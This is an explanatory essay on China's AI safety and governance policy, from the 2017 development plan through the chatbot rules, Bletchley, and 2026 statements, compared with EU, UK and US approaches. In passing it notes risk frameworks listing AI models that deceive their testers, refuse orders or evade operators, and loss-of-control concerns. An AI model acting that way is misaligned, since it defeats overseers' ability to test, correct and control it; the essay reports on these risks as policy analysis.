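# China's stated position on AI safety and governance, compared with Western approaches

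## What "AI safety" means in Chinese policy, and who speaks for the state

The Chinese government says that AI needs safety rules, and it has imposed a series of them on companies. It also says that AI must develop, because it expects the technology to bring growth and national strength. It has rejected some of the safety measures proposed in the West, above all a general slowdown of the most advanced work.

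Two answers from one official in September 2026 show why this position is hard to read. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the US company Anthropic, published an essay asking AI companies to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed. When Reuters asked for Beijing's view on 14 September, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global AI governance (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 14, 2026*). Bloomberg then asked Guo to elaborate, and on 15 September Guo called on governments to "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent [AI] from getting out of control" (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 15, 2026*). Guo also cited the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, a non-binding catalogue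 of AI risks and countermeasures that Chinese authorities had released on 14 September.

The answers conflict less than they seem to. Reuters had asked about both the calls to slow down and Amodei's argument that a Chinese lead in AI would endanger the United States. Guo did not say which of them was fear-mongering, and the ambiguity may well have been deliberate. The Chinese phrase in *中国回应AI“放缓论”倡多边主义 学者指中美AI合作需剥离战略竞争*, a report in Singapore's main Chinese-language newspaper, Lianhe Zaobao, translates literally as "spreading threat narratives", which could apply to talk of a Chinese threat at least as well as to talk of an AI threat. But *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, presented the remark as a reply to the calls for a slowdown.

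A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. A slowdown, or "pacing", means deliberately limiting how fast frontier capabilities advance, by agreement or by law. Much of the case for a slowdown rests on the risk of loss of control, meaning AI systems acting in ways that people can no longer direct, correct or stop. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little human involvement, would raise that risk by leaving people less time to notice a problem. Chinese officials use the same concepts. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from the national cybersecurity standards committee TC260, warns in its preface of AI that speeds up its own progress through recursive improvement, perhaps beyond human foresight and control.

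### One word for two ideas

The Chinese for "AI safety" is 人工智能安全. The last two characters, *anquan* (安全), mean both safety, which is about preventing accidents, and security, which is about preventing attacks and threats to the state. English usually separates the two. For example, Yicai's *如何评估人工智能可能被用于制造生物武器等风险？* (2026) carried the Chinese text of Guo's second answer, in which *anquan* appears five times in one paragraph. The ministry's English version translates it as "security" twice and as "safe" or "safety" three times.

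Outside translators also have to choose between "safety" and "security" for *anquan*. A draft Chinese standard on generative AI uses "security" in its own English title, *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service*, but the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University translated *anquan* in the draft as "safety" in most cases. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, a change that would barely show in ordinary Chinese.

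The word's breadth matters for policy because Chinese leaders use its full range of meanings. Qiao-Franco and van Beek (2025) point out in *China's Strategy for Global AI Governance* that Xi Jinping uses *anquan* to mean national security as well as technology that works properly and does not harm users. The word also appears in the official formula "development and security", which calls for the state to pursue both goals together. In 2015 Xi said, "Security is the guarantee of development, and development is the purpose of security". Which goal takes priority has varied between texts, and sometimes within one. The 2026 framework gives the two equal weight but, in the same sentence, calls innovation the "first task" (第一要务).

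TC260's list of *anquan* risks therefore includes attackers who trick a model into illegal output, models that deceive their testers or refuse orders, and foreign export controls, meaning the US limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. An English-speaking safety researcher would probably recognise the second as AI safety but be surprised to see the third.

### The 2025 standard as an example

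The clearest case of the other sense is a national standard on generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), subtitled "Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services", was published on 25 April 2025 and took effect on 1 November. According to Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, under this standard and its companions, developers filter their training data, label it by set methods, and then test the model on a bank of at least 2,000 questions. The questions must cover every type of content and every language the model offers, and developers must update them at least once a month. The model's answers must avoid 31 listed risks.

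Violations of "core socialist values", the Communist Party's official set of public values, come first on the list. This category covers undermining national unity and social stability, promoting terrorism and extremism, and endangering national security. A draft companion standard on training data, in CSET's translation, follows the same order, starting with content against socialist core values, then discrimination, commercial violations and violations of other people's rights. A regulator in Brussels would find the later items familiar but not the first, especially given the sample questions Colville examined, which were partly written by a body central to the drafting. In those samples, advocating human rights can count as a threat to state power, and Taiwan's democratization as "undermining national unity".

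The standard is formally voluntary, as the "GB/T" in its number (GB/T 45654-2025) indicates, but it is enforced in practice. According to Colville, before a developer can legally launch a model, it must file the model with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of online content and public AI services, and the model must pass the CAC's standards.

Chinese policy uses the same name for rules against forbidden political output and rules against runaway systems. The language allows this, and the institutions encourage it. TC260 published the 2025 standard on its website and compiled the risk framework under the CAC's guidance. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) reports that officials launched version 3.0 of the framework at the opening of China Cybersecurity Week. To people whose job is to protect the state and its networks, a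 chatbot that questions the Party's rule and an agent that ignores its operator are both systems out of the authorities' control. Testers also use the same method, red-teaming, to find political errors in Beijing and bioweapon recipes in San Francisco, putting awkward questions to a model to see whether it misbehaves.

Analysts disagree about how much this overlap should worry outsiders. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed an AI safety pledge that included testing their models. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, saw in it "a surprising consensus" with American developers on safeguards against catastrophic risks. Colville thinks the consensus is largely imagined. Ten of the 17 signatories also contributed to the 2025 standards, so Colville reads "safety" in the pledge as the standards use it, with political security first. Their involvement in both shows that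 the same firms work with both meanings of the word. It is weaker evidence that they meant only the political one when they signed, since a company can test its models for both dissent and dangerous capabilities.

Colville's group also asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend Uyghur cultural preservation exchange programmes. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models replied with stock statements about the government's good work. Alibaba's Qwen3 suggested some programmes and added government-sponsored ones. One question to three models is a small test, but it gives a fair idea of what "safe" output means under these rules.

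### Who speaks for the state

The people who make Chinese statements on AI differ widely in authority, but foreign coverage often reports them all as "China says". At the top are Xi, who heads both Party and state, and the Politburo, the Party's leadership body. Xi takes no direct part in day-to-day AI policymaking, as Qiao-Franco and van Beek note, but his speeches set the general direction, and lower-ranking officials and bodies repeat them, sometimes almost word for word. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that campaigns against building superintelligent AI, collected examples in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). In July 2026 Xi called for "laws and regulations, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems", and two months later TC260 put the same four items, in the same order, into its framework. Guo's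 remark about AI getting out of control also follows a line in Xi's speech about measures "to forestall loss of control", which was settled policy at the highest level before any reporter asked about it.

The State Council, China's cabinet, comes next. It issues national plans that carry weight with every ministry but are not laws. It promised a draft AI law in its legislative programmes for both 2023 and 2024, but Qiao-Franco and van Beek found that more pressing economic problems had pushed the law aside by April 2025.

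The ministries speak within their own fields, so their emphasis differs. The Foreign Ministry handles international governance. The Commerce Ministry speaks on trade, and when the United States threatened sanctions on Chinese AI companies, a spokesperson said that China opposes "politicizing and instrumentalising technology", according to the ministry's website (MOFCOM). The CAC writes regulations that can lead to fines, the industry ministry promotes and supervises the sector, and the Ministry of State Security deals with spies and foreign threats. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reported that on the weekend of Amodei's essay, a top security official accused "certain nations" of using their AI advantage to hinder innovation elsewhere.

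Standards bodies rank below the ministries. Carnegie Endowment researchers (2025) call TC260 China's most influential AI standards body. Its documents are often the most detailed evidence of official thinking, but they are not binding by themselves.

State newspapers carry even less authority. They reflect the official mood, usually in harsher language. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* quotes a China Daily editorial that called the American appeals a "coordinated play" and a Global Times editorial that called Anthropic's plan a "Cold War playbook", phrases that Guo did not use.

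Advisers and scholars have the least authority to speak for the state, though where they publish can matter more than their title. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, praised the safety framework for aiming to keep technology under human control, and China Daily reported that the commentary ran on the CAC's website. Publication there suggests approval, which an interview with a foreign newspaper would not.

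Mixing up these ranks can badly distort the picture. *Chinese Assessments of AI* (Arcesati and Creemers, April 2024) compares four Chinese documents. A State Council meeting and a vice minister of science focused on AI as a source of growth. A research institute under the industry ministry listed risks, with online information and network security near the top. A professor and a master's student claimed that the United States uses its lead in AI to maintain its hegemony. Quoting only the professor and student would make the government seem much more embattled than the vice minister described. The following sections therefore give the speaker's rank with each Chinese quotation.

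### Five questions inside one

"Does China support AI safety measures?" has no single answer, because a government can say yes to some measures and no to others. Most of the disputes since 2017 turn on five of them:

1. Content control. Should the state decide what a model may say? The 2025 standard is a detailed yes.

2. Checks before release. Must a developer satisfy a regulator before the public can use a model? China's filing system is such a check. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download, run and modify, strain any system of this kind. TC260 acknowledges that users can strip out their safeguards and that no developer can repair every copy. Chinese companies favour such models.

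3. Tests for extreme risks. Does anyone have to find out whether a model could help to build a biological weapon, attack a network unaided or evade its operators? Officials may recommend such tests without requiring them. Bloomberg's question of 15 September asked specifically about biological weapons, and Guo's reply, which promised in general terms to prevent misuse, did not mention them.

4. A general slowdown. Should every frontier developer go slower, even if no particular model has failed a test? This was Amodei's proposal.

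5. Binding international limits. Would the government accept rules that other countries could enforce against it? Guo said that "no single country or enterprise" could solve the problem alone and backed the United Nations as the main channel, in the fuller account in ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). But a consensus framework can be entirely voluntary, so support for one reveals little about support for limits with inspectors.

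A state can combine these answers in any way. It might refuse to slow down alone but accept a verified treaty, or police chatbots strictly but leave dangerous capabilities to the companies. Sun Chenghao, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told Lianhe Zaobao that the two countries agree that safety is needed but disagree about how it relates to development and who gets to define the rules. That seems right for loss of control, where the official texts are explicit, but it seems to greatly understate the disagreement over content control, where Beijing and most Western governments want different things.

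Western positions on AI safety also vary. In the United States, the heads of three leading companies wanted a slowdown in September 2026, while President Trump called the effort a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China get ahead. The White House was closer to Beijing than to Anthropic on whether to slow down. In 2024 the European Union passed the AI Act, a binding law that includes duties for developers of the most capable models. Britain began by founding a government institute in 2023 that tests frontier models, and put off a general AI law.

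## 2017 to summer 2023: growth targets, content rules and a softened chatbot law

When China's State Council published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017, the EU's AI Act was seven years away and Britain's testing institute six. The plan was mainly a growth strategy. In the text, available in English as DigiChina's *China’s ‘New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan’* (2017), the State Council described AI as an engine for the economy and a focus of competition between countries. It conceded that China still lagged developed countries in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. It set targets for three dates:

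| Year | Technology | Core AI industry | Related industries | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the world's advanced level | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan | First ethical norms, policies and regulations in some areas |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in theory, some technologies world-leading | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan | First AI laws and regulations, and the ability to assess and control AI security |
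| 2030 | The world's primary AI innovation centre | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan | More comprehensive laws, regulations and ethical norms |

The State Council wanted rules at every stage, but it saw them as support for the industry. It listed laws that "promote the development of AI" among its "guarantee measures", along with tax breaks for start-ups and programming lessons in schools. Rules for self-driving cars and service robots were to come first, so that the law would be ready for products close to market. Officials were also to study who is liable when AI causes harm and to write a code of ethics for designers.

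To ensure *anquan*, the plan called for early-warning systems, test methods, certification of AI products, and supervision of both design and use. The State Council expected jobs to be the main near-term problem and social ethics the main long-term one. It wanted to work with other countries on what the translators call "robot alienation", which probably means machines drifting away from human purposes. It also hoped AI would improve security by detecting changes in the public mood early enough for the authorities to keep society stable.

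Little of this became binding for several years. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes 2017 to early 2020 as a "Go-Go Era" of heavy investment and minimal regulation. Chinese start-ups' share of the world's equity funding for AI rose from 11% in 2016 to 48% in 2017, ahead of the American share of 38%. The Ministry of Science and Technology ran the plan, and the CAC had only a marginal part in it. But the CAC went on to write the first detailed rules, starting with news feeds.

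### News feeds, delivery riders and face swaps

In December 2016 Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, told a business magazine that the company's news app, Toutiao, needed no editor-in-chief and should not push values on its readers. An algorithm chose stories based on what each reader liked. Sheehan (2024) explains in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* that this alarmed the Party because it had always been able to hold a person responsible for featuring a story, and now there was no such person. The Party's newspaper, People's Daily, replied that month that an age of algorithms needed editors even more. In April 2018 the CAC made app stores block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks, the broadcasting regulator permanently banned another ByteDance app, and Zhang apologised.

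The regulation on recommendation algorithms that grew out of this dispute took effect on 1 March 2022. It applies to companies that use algorithms to choose what people in mainland China see online, or to set prices and work schedules. Platforms must "actively transmit positive energy" and intervene manually to keep lists of trending topics in line with official values.

Other provisions have little to do with censorship. In September 2020 the magazine Renwu described how the algorithms of two food-delivery companies, Meituan and Ele.me, set such tight delivery times that riders ran red lights and rode against traffic, and some died. The article caused a national outcry, and advisers on the regulation told Sheehan it was why the text protects the pay and rest of workers whose schedules an algorithm sets. The regulation also gives users the right to turn off recommendations and to ask for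 an explanation when an algorithm seriously affects their interests. The competition authority became a co-signatory between the draft and the final version, which added a ban on using algorithms for unfair competition, probably at the authority's request.

Platforms did add the off switches, according to the Carnegie Endowment, but a duty to spread positive energy was too vague to enforce.

The rules on synthetic media also began with a scandal. In February 2019 someone swapped one actress's face for another's in a clip from a 1994 television drama, and the clip went viral. That August a face-swapping app called Zao became the most downloaded in Apple's Chinese store within days. The CAC rushed out a first set of rules in November 2019 and issued a fuller regulation three years later, which took effect on 10 January 2023. The regulation binds companies that offer tools for generating or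 altering text, images, sound or video, and firms that supply the underlying technology. Service providers must watermark the output, put a visible label on anything that might mislead the public, review prompts and results, and register users under their real names. If a tool can edit someone's face or voice, the provider must remind users to get that person's consent.

The regulation uses the term "deep synthesis" where most people would say "deepfake". Tencent, the owner of the messaging app WeChat, had promoted that term in a 2020 report, in which it warned governments against regulating in a hurry. The CAC adopted the friendlier name but also the report's much wider definition, which may have brought AI-written text under rules that regulators had first planned for face swaps.

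Neither regulation restrains the state. Sheehan concludes that they give citizens real protection from companies but none from the Party-state.

### How algorithm filing works

Both regulations rely on algorithm filing (算法备案), which the 2022 rules created. It applies to any provider whose algorithm has "public opinion properties" or the capacity for "social mobilization", which includes most large platforms. Within ten working days of launching the service, the provider must report its name, algorithm type, field of use and the results of its own security assessment to the CAC through an online system. Because the deadline falls after launch, the filing is formally a record rather than a permit.

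The CAC published the first 30 filings in August 2022. Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, found almost nothing useful in them. The microblogging site Weibo, for example, said it ranked trending searches by adding together search, discussion and sharing popularity and multiplying the total by an "interaction rate coefficient". According to the registry's user manual, the CAC collects much more than it publishes, including the name and source of each training dataset and whether the algorithm uses biometric data. It does not appear to get the code. It also may not have understood everything it received, since at one meeting ByteDance's staff had to explain their algorithms in metaphors and simplified language.

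One expert the CAC consulted had pointed to New York City's directory of algorithms, which may have been a model for China's. New York's directory covers the city's own agencies so that residents can check on their government, while China's covers private companies, and the government sees far more of it than the public does.

### The chatbot rules, clause by clause

OpenAI released ChatGPT five days after Chinese regulators signed the synthetic media rules. The new rules technically covered it, but their authors had deepfakes in mind, and a label does little about a chatbot that gives a wrong or forbidden answer. On 11 April 2023 the CAC published a new draft on generative AI for public comment. The final version, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, came out in July and took effect on 15 August. The main changes are clear from the English texts in DigiChina's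 *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) for the draft and AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) for the final version:

| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of output | Content "shall be true and accurate" (Article 4) | Providers take "effective measures" to increase accuracy and reliability, depending on the type of service (Article 4) |
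| Training data | Providers must be able to ensure its truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity (Article 7) | Providers take effective measures to increase these qualities (Article 7) |
| Research and non-public use | No exemption (Article 2) | Exempt if the mainland public has no access to the service (Article 2) |
| Forbidden output | Filter it, and retrain the model or take similar steps within three months to prevent a repeat (Article 15) | Stop and remove it promptly, correct the model and report to the authorities, with no deadline for retraining (Article 14) |
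| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan in serious cases where no other law sets a penalty (Article 20) | No fine of its own; warnings, orders to correct, suspension of the service (Article 21) |
| Innovation | One article of general state support (Article 3) | "Equal emphasis on development and security", plus two articles on applications, computing and shared data (Articles 3, 5 and 6) |

The change on accuracy mattered most. All language models sometimes produce false statements, and in 2023 no developer knew how to prevent it. Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, called the draft's standard potentially impossible to meet. Any company with a public chatbot would have been in breach from the first day, and the CAC could have picked whom to punish. The final version only requires companies to try to make their models accurate.

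The July text's exemption for research probably clarified the rules' scope more than it reduced developers' duties. In DigiChina's translation, the draft covers research and development as well as services to the public, which would have put a university laboratory under the CAC. But the Chinese sentence can also be read as covering only those who develop or use such products to serve the public, and most of the draft's duties fell on "providers" of services in any case. The exemption would still have helped a company building a model for its own staff. It also has no upper limit, so a developer can train a model of any capability without coming under the Interim Measures, as long as it does not offer the model to the mainland public.

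Developers no longer had to retrain their models within three months each time a user found a forbidden answer, but they now had to report such content to the authorities.

The fine was small, at 100,000 yuan, or about $14,500 at the time. Penalties under the laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information still apply, and the personal information law alone allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of annual turnover. The CAC also kept the power to suspend the service, which is a more serious threat than the fine.

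The added language on innovation, including support in Articles 5 and 6 for sharing computing power and opening up public data, gives companies nothing they could claim in court. It did signal to officials that being "tolerant and cautious" towards the industry was now policy.

Several smaller changes also favoured companies. The draft required them to prevent over-reliance and addiction among all users, but the final version limits this duty to minors. It drops an explicit ban on profiling users. It requires a security assessment only for services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people, while the draft required one before any public launch.

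The July version did not soften the rules on political content. Both versions require output to conform to core socialist values and hold the provider responsible as the producer of whatever the model generates. July's list of forbidden content also added harm to "the nation's image", and a new article lets the CAC have foreign services blocked if they break the rules.

The leadership also remained interested in security. On 30 May 2023, between the two versions, Xi chaired a meeting of the Party's National Security Commission that called for better security governance of internet data and AI. The official account mentioned AI in only part of a clause and included no specific measures. But the call came from the top of the system while the CAC was revising the draft, and it is hard to read as a signal to loosen the rules.

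### From filing to something like a licence

The CAC also made it harder to launch a chatbot than the final text suggests. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a pseudonymous article by Bit Wise in the newsletter ChinaTalk, drew on interviews with Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through the process. They said that the original algorithm filing continued, largely as a formality, and that the authorities had added a second filing, with no detailed basis in the regulation, for chatbots and other public generative services.

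For this one, a company submits its security assessment, its list of blocked keywords and its bank of test questions, and gives the provincial cyberspace office accounts to test the model before launch. If the officials are not satisfied, the company adjusts the model and tries again, sometimes over several rounds. A draft standard of October 2023, a forerunner of the 2025 standard, required that over 90% of answers to sensitive prompts pass and that less than 4% of any training dataset be objectionable.

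Observers disagree about whether this amounts to a licence. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang has noted lawyers' reports that many firms merely register their assessments with local CAC offices. Sheehan thinks regulators treat filing more like licensing, because they withhold acceptance until they are satisfied that the model is safe. Bit Wise's interviews with lawyers support Sheehan on public chatbots, although the lawyers contradicted each other on details, including whether the company or the CAC starts the process.

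The system appears not to have kept many products off the market. The Carnegie Endowment counts 64 generative AI services filed in 2023 and 238 in 2024. But the CAC publishes only successful filings, so the number of companies that gave up or are still waiting is unknown.

### Why the draft changed

The evidence of influence is strongest for Chinese scholars. They held roundtables on the draft and published articles proposing specific amendments, and the Carnegie Endowment found that the final version reflected many of these proposals. Because the proposals were published before the revision, outsiders can compare them with the final text.

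Evidence about companies is thinner. The comment period closed on 10 May 2023, and Guarini Global, a law and technology programme at New York University, used public statements by industry and lawyers to infer what their comments probably said. The Carnegie Endowment says that big companies, particularly Baidu, quietly lobbied for changes. Baidu had good reason to, having launched a limited version of its chatbot, Ernie Bot, a month before the draft. But the source cited for the lobbying is a Wall Street Journal report of 16 March 2023 about the launch, which predates the draft and so cannot document lobbying over it. I think the claim is likely but unproven.

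The list of co-issuers points to a second influence. The CAC and two ministries had signed the synthetic media rules, while seven agencies issued the Interim Measures. The National Development and Reform Commission, which plans the economy, signed second, ahead of the ministries of education, science, industry and public security and the broadcasting regulator. The order of signatures in China is a rough guide to influence, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Co-signatories can also change a text, as the competition clause of 2022 suggests. The science and education ministries had an obvious interest in exempting research, and the commission had one in the articles on computing and data.

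This is an inference from what these agencies do, since their exchanges over the draft are not public. The CAC routinely issues a draft alone and brings in other agencies for the final version, so the longer list of agencies is weak evidence by itself. The planning commission's high place on that list is stronger evidence.

The Carnegie Endowment attributes the softening of the chatbot law mainly to fear of falling behind. It argues that Chinese leaders tighten control when they feel technologically strong and loosen it when they feel weak. By spring 2023 they had reasons to feel weak, since ChatGPT had shown that Chinese laboratories trailed American ones, US export controls of October 2022 threatened the supply of chips, and economic growth had dropped to about 3% in 2022. The day after the final text appeared, the legal scholar Zhang Linghan published an analysis titled "Failing to develop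 is the greatest threat to security" (不发展是最大的不安全), which uses *anquan* (security) to include economic and technological weakness.

Nearly all these pressures already existed in April, when the CAC published its strict draft, so they cannot by themselves explain why the text changed by July. They more likely made senior officials receptive to the objections. In 2021, when the economy grew by 8.4% and the state was cracking down on technology companies, the same complaints would probably have achieved less. It is harder to tell how much of the worry was about the United States and how much was about jobs and growth at home.

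Part of the change can be explained without politics, because some of the draft's duties were technically impossible and Chinese regulators often issue rules quickly and fix them later, as Sheehan describes.

### Brussels and Washington in the same years

The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, four months before the CAC's first draft on recommendation algorithms. The Commission sorted AI uses by how much they could harm people's safety or fundamental rights, and proposed banning a few, such as social scoring by public authorities. High-risk uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and many kinds of policing, would need risk management, human oversight and checks before sale. Chatbots and deepfakes would mostly need only disclosure, and the remaining uses would face no new duties. Fines could reach €30 million or 6% of worldwide turnover.

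Sheehan calls the European approach "horizontal", because one law covers all uses of AI, and the Chinese approach "vertical", because each regulation covers one family of applications. Chinese analysts had hoped to learn from the European law, but it took too long. The State Council promised an AI law that Chinese scholars expected to be more horizontal, but it was later pushed aside. A larger difference is that the Commission's proposal also applied to police forces and other public bodies, while the CAC's rules on companies do not.

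The EU had some of the same problems as China. The Commission's draft AI Act predated ChatGPT and set no duties for general-purpose models. The European Parliament added some in June 2023. The draft also required the training data of high-risk systems to be "free of errors and complete", which nobody could achieve, and the final Act of 2024 inserted "to the best extent possible". European lawmakers made nearly the same correction as the CAC, although they had no Chinese-style censorship to protect and a much slower procedure.

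The United States had no comparable law. On 21 July 2023, eight days after the CAC published the Interim Measures, the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They promised to test models before release for biological, cyber and other risks, partly with outside experts, and to protect the trained parameters of unreleased models from theft.

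These commitments gave the US government no power to stop a release, a power the CAC had in practice. But they addressed dangerous capabilities, which the Interim Measures do not require companies to test for. The two approaches overlapped mainly on labelling. The American companies promised to develop watermarks or similar tools for AI-generated content, which Chinese companies had been legally required to watermark since January.

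## July 2023 to the end of 2024: China sets out its position abroad

On 18 July 2023, five days after the CAC published its final chatbot rules, China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, presented the government's views on AI to the Security Council. It was the Council's first meeting on AI, and Britain had called and chaired it. Over the next year and a half, other Chinese officials repeated most of Zhang's points at summits and bilateral talks, often in nearly the same words.

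### Zhang Jun at the Security Council

Zhang listed five principles: ethics first, safety and controllability, fairness, openness and peaceful use. The safety principle came closest to Western concerns. According to the United Nations record, Zhang called safety "the bottom line that must be upheld" and asked for testing over the whole life cycle of AI, so that humankind keeps "the ability to press the pause button at critical moments". Another English text of the speech, AGORA's *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI* (2023), has "stop button". In both versions, Zhang asked for the power to halt a system that goes wrong, but did not propose the much broader step of slowing all frontier development.

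Zhang went further in one sentence, saying that leading technology companies should "avoid developing or using risky technologies that may have serious negative consequences". Because this covers development as well as use, it would in principle rule out some models before anyone released them. But Zhang did not define a risky technology or suggest who would decide what counts as one.

In the principles on fairness and openness, Zhang accused "certain developed countries" of building "exclusive small clubs" and maliciously obstructing the technological development of others. AGORA's version has "a certain developed country", which can only mean the United States, whose chip controls were then nine months old.

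Zhang also wanted each country to govern AI according to its own "national conditions". The American delegate, Jeffrey DeLaurentis, took nearly the opposite position, saying that no state should use AI "to censor, constrain, repress or disempower people". He named no country, but the CAC had just confirmed that Chinese chatbots must conform to core socialist values.

Zeng Yi, a scientist whom the Council had invited as an expert, gave the strongest warning of any Chinese speaker that day. He said that AI carries a risk of human extinction in both the near and long term, and suggested a Security Council working group. Zhang thanked Zeng for the briefing but did not mention extinction, so the warning is evidence of what Chinese scientists could say in public, not of government policy.

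### The Global AI Governance Initiative

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, at a Beijing forum for countries in the Belt and Road infrastructure programme. China's UN ambassador sent it to the Secretary-General five days later (United Nations, *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, 2023). The initiative carried far more authority than an ambassador's speech, and later Chinese statements drew on it heavily.

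The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) puts "equal emphasis on development and security". In it, the government called for a "testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels", with stricter management for higher tiers. Under the initiative, developers should ensure that AI "always remains under human control" and that others can review, monitor and trace it. Premier Li Qiang called human control a red line at Davos in January 2024, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing organisation Concordia AI.

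The government said that all countries, "regardless of their size, strength, or social system", have an equal right to develop and use AI. By including "social system", it was defending one-party rule as well as poor countries. It also opposed "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to hold others back, and disrupting the AI supply chain through "unilateral coercive measures". The US Commerce Department had tightened its chip controls the day before Xi's speech, but China's position was older than the new controls, since Zhang had made a similar complaint in July.

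Two other clauses get less attention. One calls on companies that supply AI abroad to obey local laws strictly, and opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in another country's "social order". The CAC had given itself the power in July to have non-compliant foreign chatbots blocked, and this clause would turn that power into an international norm. The other calls on developers to offer AI technologies to the public "under open-source terms". This is hard to reconcile with the demand for control and traceability, since nobody can monitor or recall every copy of an open-weight model, and the Initiative does not explain how to do both.

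The government supported "discussions within the United Nations framework" to set up a body to govern AI. It did not describe the body's powers, and supporting discussions commits China to very little.

### Two days at Bletchley Park

Two weeks later, Britain held the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak invited China, and Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of science and technology, spoke at the opening on 1 November 2023.

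Wu mostly repeated the Initiative. RTHK's *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023) quotes him as calling for a testing system "based on AI risk levels" and for AI that "always remains under human control". Coulter, Sandle and James reported for Reuters that he also called for equal rights to develop AI and for technology to be shared on open-source terms. According to Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit*, the delegation praised the summit as an important platform for dialogue, although Britain had organised it outside the UN.

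China then joined 27 other countries and the EU in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The signatories saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, through deliberate misuse or "unintended issues of control". They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. The language was stronger and more specific than in Zhang's speech or the Initiative, and it is the best evidence that Beijing was willing to endorse Western concerns about frontier AI.

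Signing committed China to little, however. The governments promised to identify risks together and to build their own policies, and twice allowed for differences in "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". They encouraged developers to be open about dangerous capabilities but did not require it. China signed even though the text left out its complaints about exclusive groups and trade barriers.

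The next day, ten countries, the EU and a group of leading developers including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached a more practical agreement, set out in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). They backed testing the next generation of models before and after release, covering national security, public safety and harm to society. Governments would carry out or arrange some of the tests themselves, and Britain launched its AI Safety Institute for this purpose. Sunak called the countries involved "like-minded", Rappler reported.

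China was not among them because the hosts invited it only to the ministers' meeting, as the organisers in Seoul also did six months later, according to *The AI Seoul Summit* (2024) from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington. China's absence from the testing agreement therefore does not show whether it would have accepted one. Being excluded gave Chinese officials a real example of the exclusive clubs they had been complaining about. The hosts had an obvious reason to leave China out, since testing a model for its ability to attack networks or help build weapons produces knowledge that they would not want to share with a rival.

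### Geneva, May 2024

Biden and Xi agreed at their November 2023 summit near San Francisco that government experts should meet to discuss AI risk. The experts met once in this period, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The two governments published separate summaries and no joint document, so little is publicly known about the talks.

The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) described the discussion as "candid and constructive". The US side had raised "the misuse of AI, including by the PRC", and wanted to keep lines of communication open. The Chinese summary, translated by the technology policy newsletter Geopolitechs (2024), called for the UN to be the "main channel" (主渠道) of AI governance and recorded a stern protest against US restrictions on China's AI sector. The two sides agreed that AI brings both opportunities and risks.

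Geopolitechs called this "dialogue for the sake of dialogue" and noted that the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese team, although the arms control department normally negotiates on global AI governance. The newsletter concluded that Beijing saw the meeting mainly as a matter of relations with Washington, with AI safety second. That is plausible, but the team also included the CAC and the ministries for science and industry, which suggests the meeting was not purely diplomatic. The US team included the Commerce Department, which runs the chip controls.

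Chinese and American experts also had different concerns. In meetings the newsletter's author attended, Americans mostly asked whether China took catastrophic risks seriously, such as AI that helps to make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Most of the Chinese participants were more concerned with China's right to develop AI and with how far US controls would go. Some thought China was already ahead on regulation, because its companies had legal duties while American companies had mostly made voluntary promises.

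Chinese rules were stricter, but not on the dangers the Americans were asking about. The United States had gone somewhat further on those by then, since Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. But the next president could easily cancel the order, and the Chinese experts knew an election was coming.

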